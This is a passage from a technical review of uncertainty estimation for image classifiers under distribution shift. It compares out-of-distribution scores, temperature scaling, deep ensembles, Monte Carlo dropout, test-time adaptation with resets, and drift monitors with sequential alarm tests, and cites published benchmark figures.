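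*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that scores taken from an ordinary classifier don't measure whether an image comes from another distribution. Energy, for example, measures how much support the classifier gives the known classes, which may be high for an animal outside those classes that resembles a cat. The objection matters less for catching wrong predictions, since support for the known classes is directly relevant to whether a prediction is correct.

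### Which scores to run

For a shift that doesn't change the labels, softmax confidence in 64-bit precision is the score to try first. Entropy will usually do about as well (9.75 compared with 9.77 for the transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10). A more complicated score is worth using only if it detects wrong predictions better than either of these, at mild and strong severities.

For new classes, it makes sense to add one score based on the logits, such as energy, and one based on features. The tester should choose between them by testing both on the network that will be used. For feature-based scores, it is important to also corrupt the images of known classes, because several of these scores did worse than guessing when Lee and colleagues did this.

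A camera that may encounter both kinds of shift can use two scores and reject an image if either is too high. This reduces coverage somewhat. If each threshold rejects 5% of ordinary images, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how many images both reject. Setting each threshold to reject 2.5% keeps the total at or below 5%. The tester should compare the pair with softmax confidence alone at the same total rejection rate, since the pair could otherwise look better only because it rejects more images.

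Using two scores still doesn't reliably identify what went wrong. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examined Mahalanobis distance, energy and another score on a CIFAR-10 classifier. All three separated unfamiliar images from ordinary ones well, but their values overlapped heavily across types of shift, and even a small network trained to identify the type from the scores was much less accurate. A person has to look at the rejected images to find out whether the lens needs cleaning or a new animal has walked past.

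A comparison of uncertainty scores should include every score on every test. For an ensemble, that means reporting total entropy, expected entropy and mutual information on both the corrupted images and the new classes. All three are computed from the same predictions, so reporting them all requires no extra model runs.

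## How calibration methods and ensembles fare under both kinds of shift

Most of the scores in the previous section use a network's output unchanged, but a developer can also try to improve the probabilities, either by correcting one network's output or by averaging several predictions. On corrupted images, averaging over separately trained networks has held up better than a correction fitted on clean images. The evidence for new classes is more limited. Some recent networks also complicate the usual advice because they start out underconfident rather than overconfident.

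### Three ways to change the probabilities

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before softmax:

confidence = largest value of softmax(z / T).

With T = 2, the logits of the clear cat photograph (3, 1 and 0) become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Fitting the temperature takes four steps:

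1. Set aside labelled images that the network didn't train on.
2. Run the network on them once and store the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood on these images.
4. Divide the logits of all later images by that T.

Guo and colleagues, who introduced temperature scaling as a way to calibrate neural networks, used it to reduce the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Temperature scaling fits a single number. A more flexible correction that fits about 10,000 numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfit the 5,000 images set aside for calibration. One number was enough because the network was uniformly overconfident. A network that already classifies almost all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

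A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks by default. Each network trains on the whole training set but starts from different random weights and sees the images in a different order. Giving each network its own random sample of the images made the results worse, probably because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

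An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they disagree about the class. Suppose three networks choosing between cat and dog give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The ensemble's confidence in "cat" is the average, 0.73. The third network predicts "dog" with confidence 0.6, so the members' average confidence is 0.80. Lowering confidence in this way helps if the classifier is overconfident but does harm if it is underconfident.

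Monte Carlo dropout, which FD-Shifts also used, averages many passes through one network, each with different random parts switched off. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on afterwards and showed mathematically that this approximates an average over many settings of the weights that fit the training data. The method works on any network trained with dropout, without retraining. Ten passes take as much computing as an ensemble of ten networks, but the developer trains and stores only one.

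### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

With two classes, a gap of 4 between the logits gives a confidence of 98%. If such predictions are right 88% of the time on clean images, the best temperature is 2, which halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%.

In fog, predictions with the same gap of 4 may be right only 60% of the time, but the temperature is still 2, so the confidence is 88%. Lowering the confidence to 60% would require a temperature of about 10, and nothing in the logits of these images indicates that the temperature should change.

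| | Logit gap | Confidence with T = 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 4 | 88% | 88% |
| Fog that shrinks the gap | 0.8 | 60% | 60% |
| Fog that leaves the gap unchanged | 4 | 88% | 60% |

The second row shows that a fixed temperature can work under a shift if the logits move closer together at the right rate as accuracy falls. Real networks usually fall between the last two rows. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the training, validation and test images all come from the same distribution.

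Temperature scaling also does little to separate wrong predictions from right ones. With two classes, it doesn't change the order of the confidence values, and with more classes it usually changes that order only slightly. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* gives this as the reason for a negative result on degraded images, arguing that rescaling redistributes probability but cannot create a signal the model lacks.

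### The 2019 Google study

Ovadia and colleagues ran the comparison that later work builds on. They used 20-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks for ImageNet. They fitted the temperature on clean images, built ensembles of ten networks, and averaged 128 passes for dropout. The 16 corruptions at five levels gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE over these versions.

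| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was only slightly worse than the ensemble at the median (0.049 and 0.037) but much worse at the upper quartile (0.180 and 0.110). At the lower quartile it was slightly better (0.022 and 0.031), probably because averaging lowers the ensemble's confidence even on images where accuracy is still high. All the methods did about equally well at mild severities, and the ensemble did better than the others as the corruptions got stronger.

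Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong corruption, so the ensemble's advantage did not come only from having more parameters. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

Although dropout does well in this table, its median Brier score on ImageNet was 0.754, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667. (These scores are not divided by the number of classes.) Dropout's confidence matched its accuracy better, but its probabilities were worse overall, so it must have become worse at telling the classes apart. Applying dropout only before the last layer takes less computation, but it did not improve calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where its median ECE was 0.136.

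The methods ranked in much the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on handwritten digits. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single value, did best on digits. The researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet, so a comparison on digits alone would have led to the wrong choice of method for photographs.

### High entropy on house numbers

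When Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on images from new classes, house numbers (SVHN), temperature scaling gave the highest entropy, although it did worse than the ensemble and dropout on corrupted images.

This reversal shows that a method's results on corrupted images don't predict how uncertain it will be about new classes. It doesn't show that temperature scaling is better at detecting new classes, because a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of predictions for every image, and detection depends on the difference in entropy between images from new classes and ordinary images.

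Take a two-class network with a logit gap of 6 on an ordinary image and 3 on a house number:

| | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| House number | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The entropy of the house number more than doubles, but the two images stay in the same order. If all the images keep their order, AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling can still change which images a system rejects. A system that rejects every image with a confidence below 0.9 would accept both images at T = 1 but reject the house number at T = 2. Raising the threshold to 0.988 at T = 1 would have the same effect.

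In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) later measured entropy and detection together. BatchEnsemble is a lightweight substitute for an ensemble whose members share almost all their weights. They followed the Google protocol with an 18-layer network and five training runs per method, but used CIFAR-10-C only at severity 5 and did not include temperature scaling.

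| Method | ECE, severity 5 | Entropy, CIFAR-10 | Entropy, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.323 | 0.073 | 0.480 | 89.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.251 | 0.120 | 0.608 | 88.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.308 | 0.088 | 0.495 | 88.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 0.136 | 0.829 | 92.4% |

Dropout raised the entropy of predictions on the house numbers by about a quarter, but its AUROC was no better than the single network's. The ensemble improved both entropy and AUROC. It also had an advantage at severity 5, but its confidence and accuracy still differed by about 20 points there (ECE 0.206, accuracy 57.5%).

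BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network. In a separate test on handwritten digits, its members made nearly identical predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues note that the method's inventors had better results with larger networks and longer training, so these results may not hold at every scale. A tester can check any low-compute ensemble by counting how often its members disagree, since averaging their predictions can't change much if they almost never do.

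### Fitting the temperature on damaged images

A temperature fitted on clean images is too low for corrupted ones, so an obvious remedy is to fit it on corrupted images. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) made six copies of their calibration images, one clean and five pixelated at increasing severity. Their first method fits one temperature on all six copies together. Their second fits a separate temperature on each copy, computes the average confidence on the new, unlabelled images, and uses the temperature of the copy whose average confidence is closest.

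Fitting one temperature on all the copies gave a higher temperature, which improved calibration at high severities but worsened it at low ones. The matching method improved calibration at high severities without worsening it at low ones, even for corruptions other than pixelation. About 100 unlabelled images were enough to choose the matching copy.

The matching method also helped on natural shifts. On ImageNet-Sketch, ECE was 22.3% for the uncorrected network, 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, 15.9% with one temperature for all copies and 10.7% with matching. On the version of ImageNetV2 closest to the original, there was less to correct, and ECE was 4.8% with ordinary temperature scaling and 4.4% with matching.

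But the matching method uses the network's confidence to estimate how strong the shift is. If confidence stays high on unfamiliar images, the method treats them as clean. This seems to have happened on Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, such as clip art and product photographs. In 4 of the 12 combinations of training and test style, matching gave exactly the same ECE as ordinary temperature scaling (as high as 28.1%), which suggests that it had chosen the clean copy. Averaged over all 12, its ECE was slightly higher (14.3% compared with 13.9%). Su and colleagues' results on unfamiliar subtypes suggest the same weakness.

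### Adding a few unrelated images

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested calibration under natural shifts, using 420 trained models and eight tasks. Four tasks were medical, covering breast density in mammograms, chest X-rays, eye disease and tumours in tissue slides. Their shifts included new scanners, patients and staining methods. The other four tasks used photographs of animals and objects, with shifts to new subtypes, locations or styles.

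For a single network, the most effective change was adding a small number of texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the ordinary calibration images. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, even the medical ones. Temperature scaling with textures was the most consistent method and at least as good as a more complicated one designed for shifts. After accounting for the textures, the researchers found no significant differences between the calibration methods they tried.

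Suppose, for example, that the calibration set has 1,000 ordinary images with a logit gap of 4, of which 880 are classified correctly. Add 100 unrelated images with the same gap and label them at random, so that about 50 count as correct. Then 930 of 1,100 are correct, or 84.5%, and the fitted temperature rises from 2 to about 2.4. On foggy images with the same gap and an accuracy of 60%, overconfidence falls from 28 points to about 25. On ordinary images, which were perfectly calibrated before, confidence is now 3.5 points too low.

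The same trade-off appeared on five of the eight tasks in the experiments, where improving calibration under shift tended to make it worse on ordinary images. Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images gave a good compromise for most tasks, but the best amount varied. Because the correction is the same for every image, it would worsen calibration most of the time in a system where shifts are rare.

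They also tried to prevent overconfidence during training by combining label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability slightly below 1 for the right class, with entropy regularisation, which rewards it for spreading its probabilities. The combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when no correction was applied after training. Once a correction was applied, these training methods had no consistent advantage, so a developer who can fit a temperature doesn't need them.

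### Why textures help single networks but not ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three trained models. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction was used. But adding textures to the calibration set often made the ensembles' calibration worse under shift, and the harm was even greater on ordinary images.

The study did not isolate the cause, but averaging may explain it. If the members are well calibrated on ordinary images, the ensemble will usually be more accurate and less confident than they are, so it is already underconfident on those images. Under a shift, the fall in accuracy offsets some of that underconfidence. Adding textures lowers each member's confidence, and averaging then lowers it again, sometimes too far. This explanation fits best when the correction comes before averaging. Adding textures also did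 harm when the correction came after averaging, and the reason for that is less obvious.

The order of the two steps matters for ordinary temperature scaling too, and the better order depends on whether shifts are expected. Correcting each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on the shifted images. Averaging first, then fitting one temperature, gave a lower ECE on ordinary images in five tasks, because it removes the underconfidence that averaging introduces.

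Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. These models are pretrained on very large, varied datasets and then adapted to a task. They were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was applied, and the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size.

### Networks that start out underconfident

The Google study concluded that uncertainty estimates get worse as shift increases, whatever the method. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that this does not hold for the ECE of some networks. They compared three recent ImageNet networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and 19 corruptions at five severities.

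The recent networks were more accurate on ordinary images than the older ones but clearly underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. As the corruptions became more severe, the ECE of the older networks rose as expected, but that of the recent ones fell. On ImageNetV2, ECE rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent ones.

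The recent networks' confidence still falls more slowly than their accuracy. It merely starts below accuracy, so the two come closer together before confidence ends up too high. An invented network illustrates this, along with the effect of a temperature fitted on clean images:

| | Accuracy | Confidence, uncorrected | Confidence, temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 86% | 77% | 86% |
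| Severely corrupted images | 60% | 58% | 70% |

Without a correction, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 9 points on clean images to 2 on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling removes the gap on clean images but widens it to 10 points on corrupted ones. EVA followed this pattern, as temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The other corrections also worsened its calibration at these levels. For ConvNeXt, correction improved calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

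A developer can check for this danger by looking at the fitted temperature. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, which usually helps under a shift as well, but one below 1 raises confidence on every image and removes the underconfidence that would have offset overconfidence under a shift. This check follows from the formula and fits the results of Hekler and colleagues, although they did not propose it.

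A falling ECE is therefore not enough to show that a network responds well to damage. If the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, goes from −9 points to −2 and then to +5 as damage increases, ECE first falls and then rises, even though confidence drops more slowly than accuracy throughout.

The new pattern also depended on the data. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions and corrupted the test images, ECE again rose with the error rate, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the robustness on ImageNet came from the training, particularly pretraining on large amounts of similar data, rather than the architecture. So the older finding that ECE rises with the error rate doesn't hold for some ImageNet classifiers, but a hospital shouldn't expect its own fine-tuned network to be an exception.

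### Results from 2026 on large pretrained models

Pretraining on similar images doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures. Some were foundation models pretrained on such pictures, and others were trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers trained only a final layer for each task and added clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

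On clean images, the satellite and general models had similar accuracy (84.7% and 83.9%) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). Under corruption, the satellite models became more overconfident at every severity. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour images, their ECE under clouds at severity 3 was 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the general models. As the images got worse, the satellite models' features changed less but lost just as much useful information, and the models' confidence stayed high. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that training a network to be less sensitive to disturbances can also keep its confidence from falling when it should.

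The models' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking under shift. For clouds at severity 3, the rank correlation between clean and shifted ECE was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Lehmann and colleagues also tried the standard remedies on their four classification datasets. Neither a temperature fitted on 400 clean images nor an ensemble counteracted the decline. A Gaussian-process layer, which represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The ensemble result may not carry over to deep ensembles, because the five members were final layers on the same fixed encoder. If the encoder produces misleading features for a cloudy scene, all five receive them. At severity 5, cloud covered the whole scene and average accuracy was only 15%, so the labelled content may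 often have been impossible to see.

Vision-language models can be fairly well calibrated before any adaptation. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), an unadapted model had an average ECE of 4.4% on held-out classes from ten datasets, ranging from 1.6% on common objects (Caltech101) to 9.1% on satellite images. But calibration depends on how the model's outputs are scaled. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) explains that raw similarities between images and texts give nearly uniform probabilities, and that a temperature tuned on labelled source images often fails to transfer under a shift. Its method instead fits the temperature on the new, unlabelled images, bringing the model's probabilities as close as possible to those of an ordinary classifier for the task. That classifier may itself be overconfident, so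 the resulting probabilities are more useful than the raw ones but still imperfect.

Adapting a vision-language model to the test images can worsen its calibration. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) describes miscalibration as a problem of test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the text descriptions while the model is in use. It proposes a temperature-based correction that requires extra computing. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) compares five kinds of test-time adaptation on ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, measuring both accuracy and ECE. Both measures are necessary because adaptation can raise accuracy and ECE together, as it did in Sabour and colleagues' results. The four sets are also better examined separately than averaged, because ImageNet-A contains only images chosen for their difficulty.

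Better corrections fitted on clean images may still be possible. *TrustMix* (2026) describes one that had the lowest ECE, or was statistically tied for the lowest, at severity 5 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two networks per dataset. It remained competitive on clean images, but its advantage in negative log-likelihood was less consistent, and other methods did better on some networks. The corruption tests used only the highest severity, so it is unclear how the method performs under milder corruption, where temperature scaling usually does well.

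### Which method to test first

For corruptions of rising severity, the first method to try is a deep ensemble of about five networks, with a temperature fitted to each member before averaging. There is good evidence for ensembles, which outperformed single networks in the Google study, in Zamyatin and colleagues' smaller version of it, and on the natural shifts studied by Roschewitz and colleagues. The evidence for fitting the temperatures before averaging is weaker because it comes only from the Roschewitz study, which had no severity levels.

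A tester who can run only one network should compare it with and without temperature scaling at every severity, and plot the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for both. If the fitted temperature is above 1, scaling is likely to help, though not enough at the highest severities. If it is below 1, the unscaled network may be better under severe shift. These expectations rest mainly on results from a few ImageNet networks, so the tester should still run the comparison.

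When the images come from a new place or in a new style but the classes stay the same, an ensemble is again the first choice, preferably of fine-tuned pretrained networks. For a single network, temperature scaling with about 10% unrelated images is worth trying first. Results on eight varied tasks support this, but they all come from one study, and how much the method worsens results on ordinary images needs to be measured each time. If labelled images from the new scanner or camera are available, fitting the temperature on some of them and testing on the rest is more direct than any of these methods, because both sets then come from the same distribution.

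For detecting new classes, temperature scaling is hardly worth testing because it barely changes the ranking of the images. It is reasonable to start with the confidence or entropy of an ensemble's average prediction, alongside the energy and feature-based scores of a single network. The evidence for ensembles is thin. They raised AUROC from 89.3% to 92.4% for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the new images were house numbers, which look very different from the training images. The viceroy butterfly example gives reason to doubt that the gain would be as large for new classes that resemble the training classes.

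## Testing shifts that unfold over time

The tests so far ignore the order of the images. That is enough for a fixed network, but not for a classifier that keeps updating itself or a monitor that averages recent results. Testing either of these requires a stream, meaning a fixed sequence of images in which conditions change at known points.

### The same images in two orders

Test-time adaptation lets a network update itself during use, without labels. The best-known method, Tent, adjusts the network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal features to a common mean and spread. After each batch of images, Tent updates these layers to lower the entropy of the predictions. This makes the network more confident in those predictions, which helps as long as most of them are right.

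*Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (Döbler, Marsden and Yang, 2022) tests several such methods on two streams of corrupted images. In the first, the 15 standard corruptions arrive one after another, all at severity 5. In the second, each corruption climbs from severity 1 to 5 and returns to 1 before the next begins. The table gives the error on the severity-5 images alone, so the two streams are compared at the same severity.

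| Method | CIFAR-100-C, severity 5 only | CIFAR-100-C, climbing | ImageNet-C, severity 5 only | ImageNet-C, climbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 46.4% | 46.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Normalisation recomputed for each batch | 35.4% | 35.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Tent | 60.9% | 75.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% |
| AdaContrast | 33.4% | 35.9% | 65.5% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 32.5% | 28.3% | 62.7% | 43.1% |
| Robust mean teacher | 29.0% | 26.9% | 59.8% | 41.5% |

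The first two rows don't change with the order because neither method carries information from one batch to the next. The climbing order lowers CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C by 19.6 points but raises Tent's error on CIFAR-100-C by 15.0 points.

CoTTA and the robust mean teacher both keep a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. The first copy learns from the teacher's predictions. At severity 1 most of those predictions are right, so the network has already adapted well by the time it reaches severity 5. Tent has no teacher to protect it, and its mistakes lead to more mistakes. In the severity-5 stream for CIFAR-100-C, its error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption (Gaussian noise) to 90.4% on the last (JPEG compression), where the fixed network's error was 41.2%. Tent's final error is due more to JPEG compression coming last than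 to the corruption itself, so a tester should run the corruptions in several orders and average the results.

The climbing stream also has nine stages per corruption, while the other has one, so Tent's errors have more time to build up. The streams therefore differ in length as well as speed. To isolate speed, a tester can give every stream the same first condition, last condition and total number of images, and vary only how many images the transition takes (say 1, 1,000 and 10,000).

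### Continuously Changing Corruptions

The usual long stream for ImageNet classifiers joins the 15 severity-5 corruption sets end to end, which gives 750,000 images. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) criticised this stream because it is too short to show whether a slowly declining method will stabilise or fail, its difficulty jumps from one corruption to the next, and every transition is abrupt. Their replacement, the Continuously Changing Corruptions benchmark, has runs of 7.5 million images.

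Each image in it carries two corruptions, applied one after the other. Press and colleagues interpolated the preset settings of ImageNet-C to get severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25. They then measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 photographs for every pair of corruptions at every pair of severities, which took more than 463 million corrupted images. With this table they could build a path from, say, motion blur to Gaussian noise along which difficulty hardly changes:

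1. Start with motion blur alone, at the severity that brings the fixed ResNet-50 closest to a target accuracy.
2. Either lower the blur by 0.25 or raise the noise by 0.25, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target.
3. Draw 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs, depending on the chosen speed, crop and flip them at random, and apply the current mixture.
4. Repeat until only the noise is left, then start towards the next corruption.

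The target accuracy is 34% in the easy version, 17% in the medium and 2% in the hard. Each version has nine runs, one for each combination of three speeds and three orders of corruptions. The table gives mean accuracy over whole runs for a ResNet-50.

| Method | ImageNet-C joined end to end | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed network | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation recomputed for each batch | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
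| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a version of Tent that skips images with uncertain or repetitive predictions. On the short stream it beat every earlier method, but on the medium version of the long stream it did far worse than a network that never adapts, an outcome Press and colleagues call collapse. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values, avoided collapse with the ResNet-50. With a vision transformer, EATA was more accurate than the fixed network on the short stream (44.4% compared with 40.1%) but less accurate on the medium version of the long stream (38.5% compared with 42.0%).

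These results all measure accuracy, but collapse probably harms uncertainty estimates more. A method that lowers entropy at every step can raise confidence while accuracy falls, and a monitor based on confidence would then show an improvement. Anyone who runs this benchmark should also store confidence and plot it over time next to accuracy.

The benchmark's constant difficulty helps isolate the effect of adaptation on confidence. If a network's accuracy stays steady, its average confidence should too, so a long upward trend in an adapting network's confidence must come from the adaptation. But because the difficulty is constant, the benchmark can't show whether confidence falls as conditions get worse, and testing that requires a stream of increasing severity.

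### When to reset

RDumb, the last row of the table, is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 update steps, or 64,000 images. Press and colleagues chose the interval on the four spare corruptions of ImageNet-C, where accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaks after about 12,500 images and then falls more slowly than it rose.

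Resetting at a fixed interval ignores the state of the network, so two papers from 2026 propose ways to reset only when necessary. A collapsing network assigns almost every image to a few classes. To detect this, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, average the logits over each batch, apply softmax and compute how concentrated the result is. When the concentration exceeds its own running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start. The larger the excess, the more layers they reset. On the hard version of the benchmark, the correlation between concentration and accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88, and they report a 44% improvement on the previous best method. Images from a real camera could trigger a reset without any collapse, for example if a herd of deer stood in front of it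 for an hour.

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, watches the entropy of the predictions. The method keeps a running mean and standard deviation and resets all the adapted weights when the current entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. On the medium version, in streams of one million images, the gain depended strongly on how fast the corruptions changed:

| Images per step of the transition | Fixed network | Reset every 1,000 steps | Reset on unusual entropy |
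|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.8% | 37.4% | 43.1% |
| 2,000 | 17.2% | 42.7% | 44.3% |
| 5,000 | 17.5% | 44.7% | 45.2% |
| Average | 16.8% | 41.6% | 44.2% |

At the slowest speed, the simple schedule did almost as well. Partial resets, which move the weights only part of the way back, averaged 41.7%, no better than the schedule. Accuracy also varied with the threshold, from 43.5% at 2 standard deviations to 42.8% at 3. The streams were less than a seventh as long as the original ones, so they are a weaker test for slow collapse.

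### Delay, false alarms and the errors in between

A monitor doesn't change the classifier. It watches the stream and calls for help, and four measures describe how well it does this:

- **Detection delay** is the number of images between the start of a change and the alarm.
- **The false-alarm rate** is how often the alarm sounds when nothing has changed. Its inverse, the average number of images before a false alarm, is the average run length.
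- **Extra errors before the alarm** are the mistakes beyond those the classifier would have made without the change.
- **Coverage in a moving window**, for prediction sets, is the share of the last 100 or so images whose set contained the right class.

Suppose a classifier gets 10% of its images wrong, and an alarm sounds when the average error over the last 500 images passes 15%. If the error jumps to 40%, then, ignoring sampling noise, each new image adds 0.30/500 to the average, which passes 15% after 84 images. By then the classifier has made about 84 × 0.30 = 25 extra errors.

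If the error instead rises steadily to 40% over 30,000 images, it grows by 0.001 percentage points per image. The average over the window lags 250 images behind the current error, so it passes 15% after about 5,250 images. By then the drift has caused 0.00001 × 5,250² / 2, or about 138, extra errors. That is more than five times as many as the abrupt shift caused, although the drift added fewer errors per image.

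The delay of 5,250 images is much longer than 84, but for the first 5,000 of those images the error was within the 15% that the operator had agreed to tolerate. The alarm came 250 images after the error crossed that limit. A report on gradual drift should give both the total delay and the delay after the limit is crossed.

The length of the window sets the balance between delay and false alarms:

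| Window | Jump: delay | Jump: extra errors | Drift: delay | Drift: extra errors | Chance that an unchanged stream is over the line at a given moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images | 17 | 5 | 5,050 | 128 | 4% |
| 500 images | 84 | 25 | 5,250 | 138 | 0.02% |
| 2,000 images | 334 | 100 | 6,000 | 180 | Practically zero |

A window of 100 images detects the jump soonest but would raise false alarms throughout the day. With 500 images, a false alarm occurs roughly once in 300,000 images, or every three or four days for a camera that takes one picture a second. For the drift, the size of the window matters far less than the tolerated limit. Lowering that limit from 15% to 13% would cut the delay with the middle window to about 3,250 images and the extra errors to 53.

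The tester needs long stretches of unchanged images to measure the false-alarm rate. If a stream has 10,000 unchanged images before the change, the tester can't distinguish a rate of one false alarm per 50,000 images from one per million.

These tests require knowing which predictions were wrong, but in use the true labels often arrive weeks later or never. Deployed monitors therefore often track a proxy, such as average entropy or confidence. The proxy's usefulness depends on how strongly it responds to the shift. On unfamiliar subtypes, the confidence of Su and colleagues' ImageNet network fell little more than a third as much as its accuracy. At that ratio, a monitor set to alert at a 5-point drop in confidence would do so only after accuracy had dropped by almost 14 points. A tester who has labels should measure both the proxy and the true error during the same shift and report how long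 each takes to reveal it.

### Alarms that allow constant checking

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If an operator tests fresh images every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is 64%. A sequential test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the operator looks.

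Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, built one for the error rate, and it also works for any other bounded loss, such as the Brier score. (Negative log-likelihood has no upper limit, so it doesn't qualify.) They want an alarm for harmful shifts only, which rules out tests that react to any change in the images. Before deployment, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the classifier's original error. During use, the operator updates a lower confidence bound on the running error, meaning the average expected error over all images since monitoring began. The alarm sounds when

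lower bound on running error > upper bound on original error + tolerance.

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with the chosen probability. The images need only be independent of one another, so their distribution can drift in any way.

The bounds delay the alarm. If the classifier got 10% of 10,000 labelled test images wrong, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard and rather loose bound, puts its original error at no more than 11.4% with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm then goes off only when there is evidence that the running error is above 16.4%. With only 1,000 test images, that threshold rises to 19.3%. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend newer bounds that are tighter because they take account of how much the losses vary, so the alarm can go off earlier.

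The running average also reacts slowly to a late shift because it counts every image since the start. Suppose the error jumps from 10% to 40% after 10,000 images. Even without any confidence bounds, the running average doesn't pass 15% until 2,000 images later, after 600 extra errors. The 500-image window took 84 images and 25 extra errors. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every image and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This changes the guarantee. A false alarm will eventually occur in an endless stream, and δ, the limit on each test's false alarm probability, now controls the average number of images before that happens, called the average run length. It is at least 1/δ images when the unchanged images are independent and come from one distribution.

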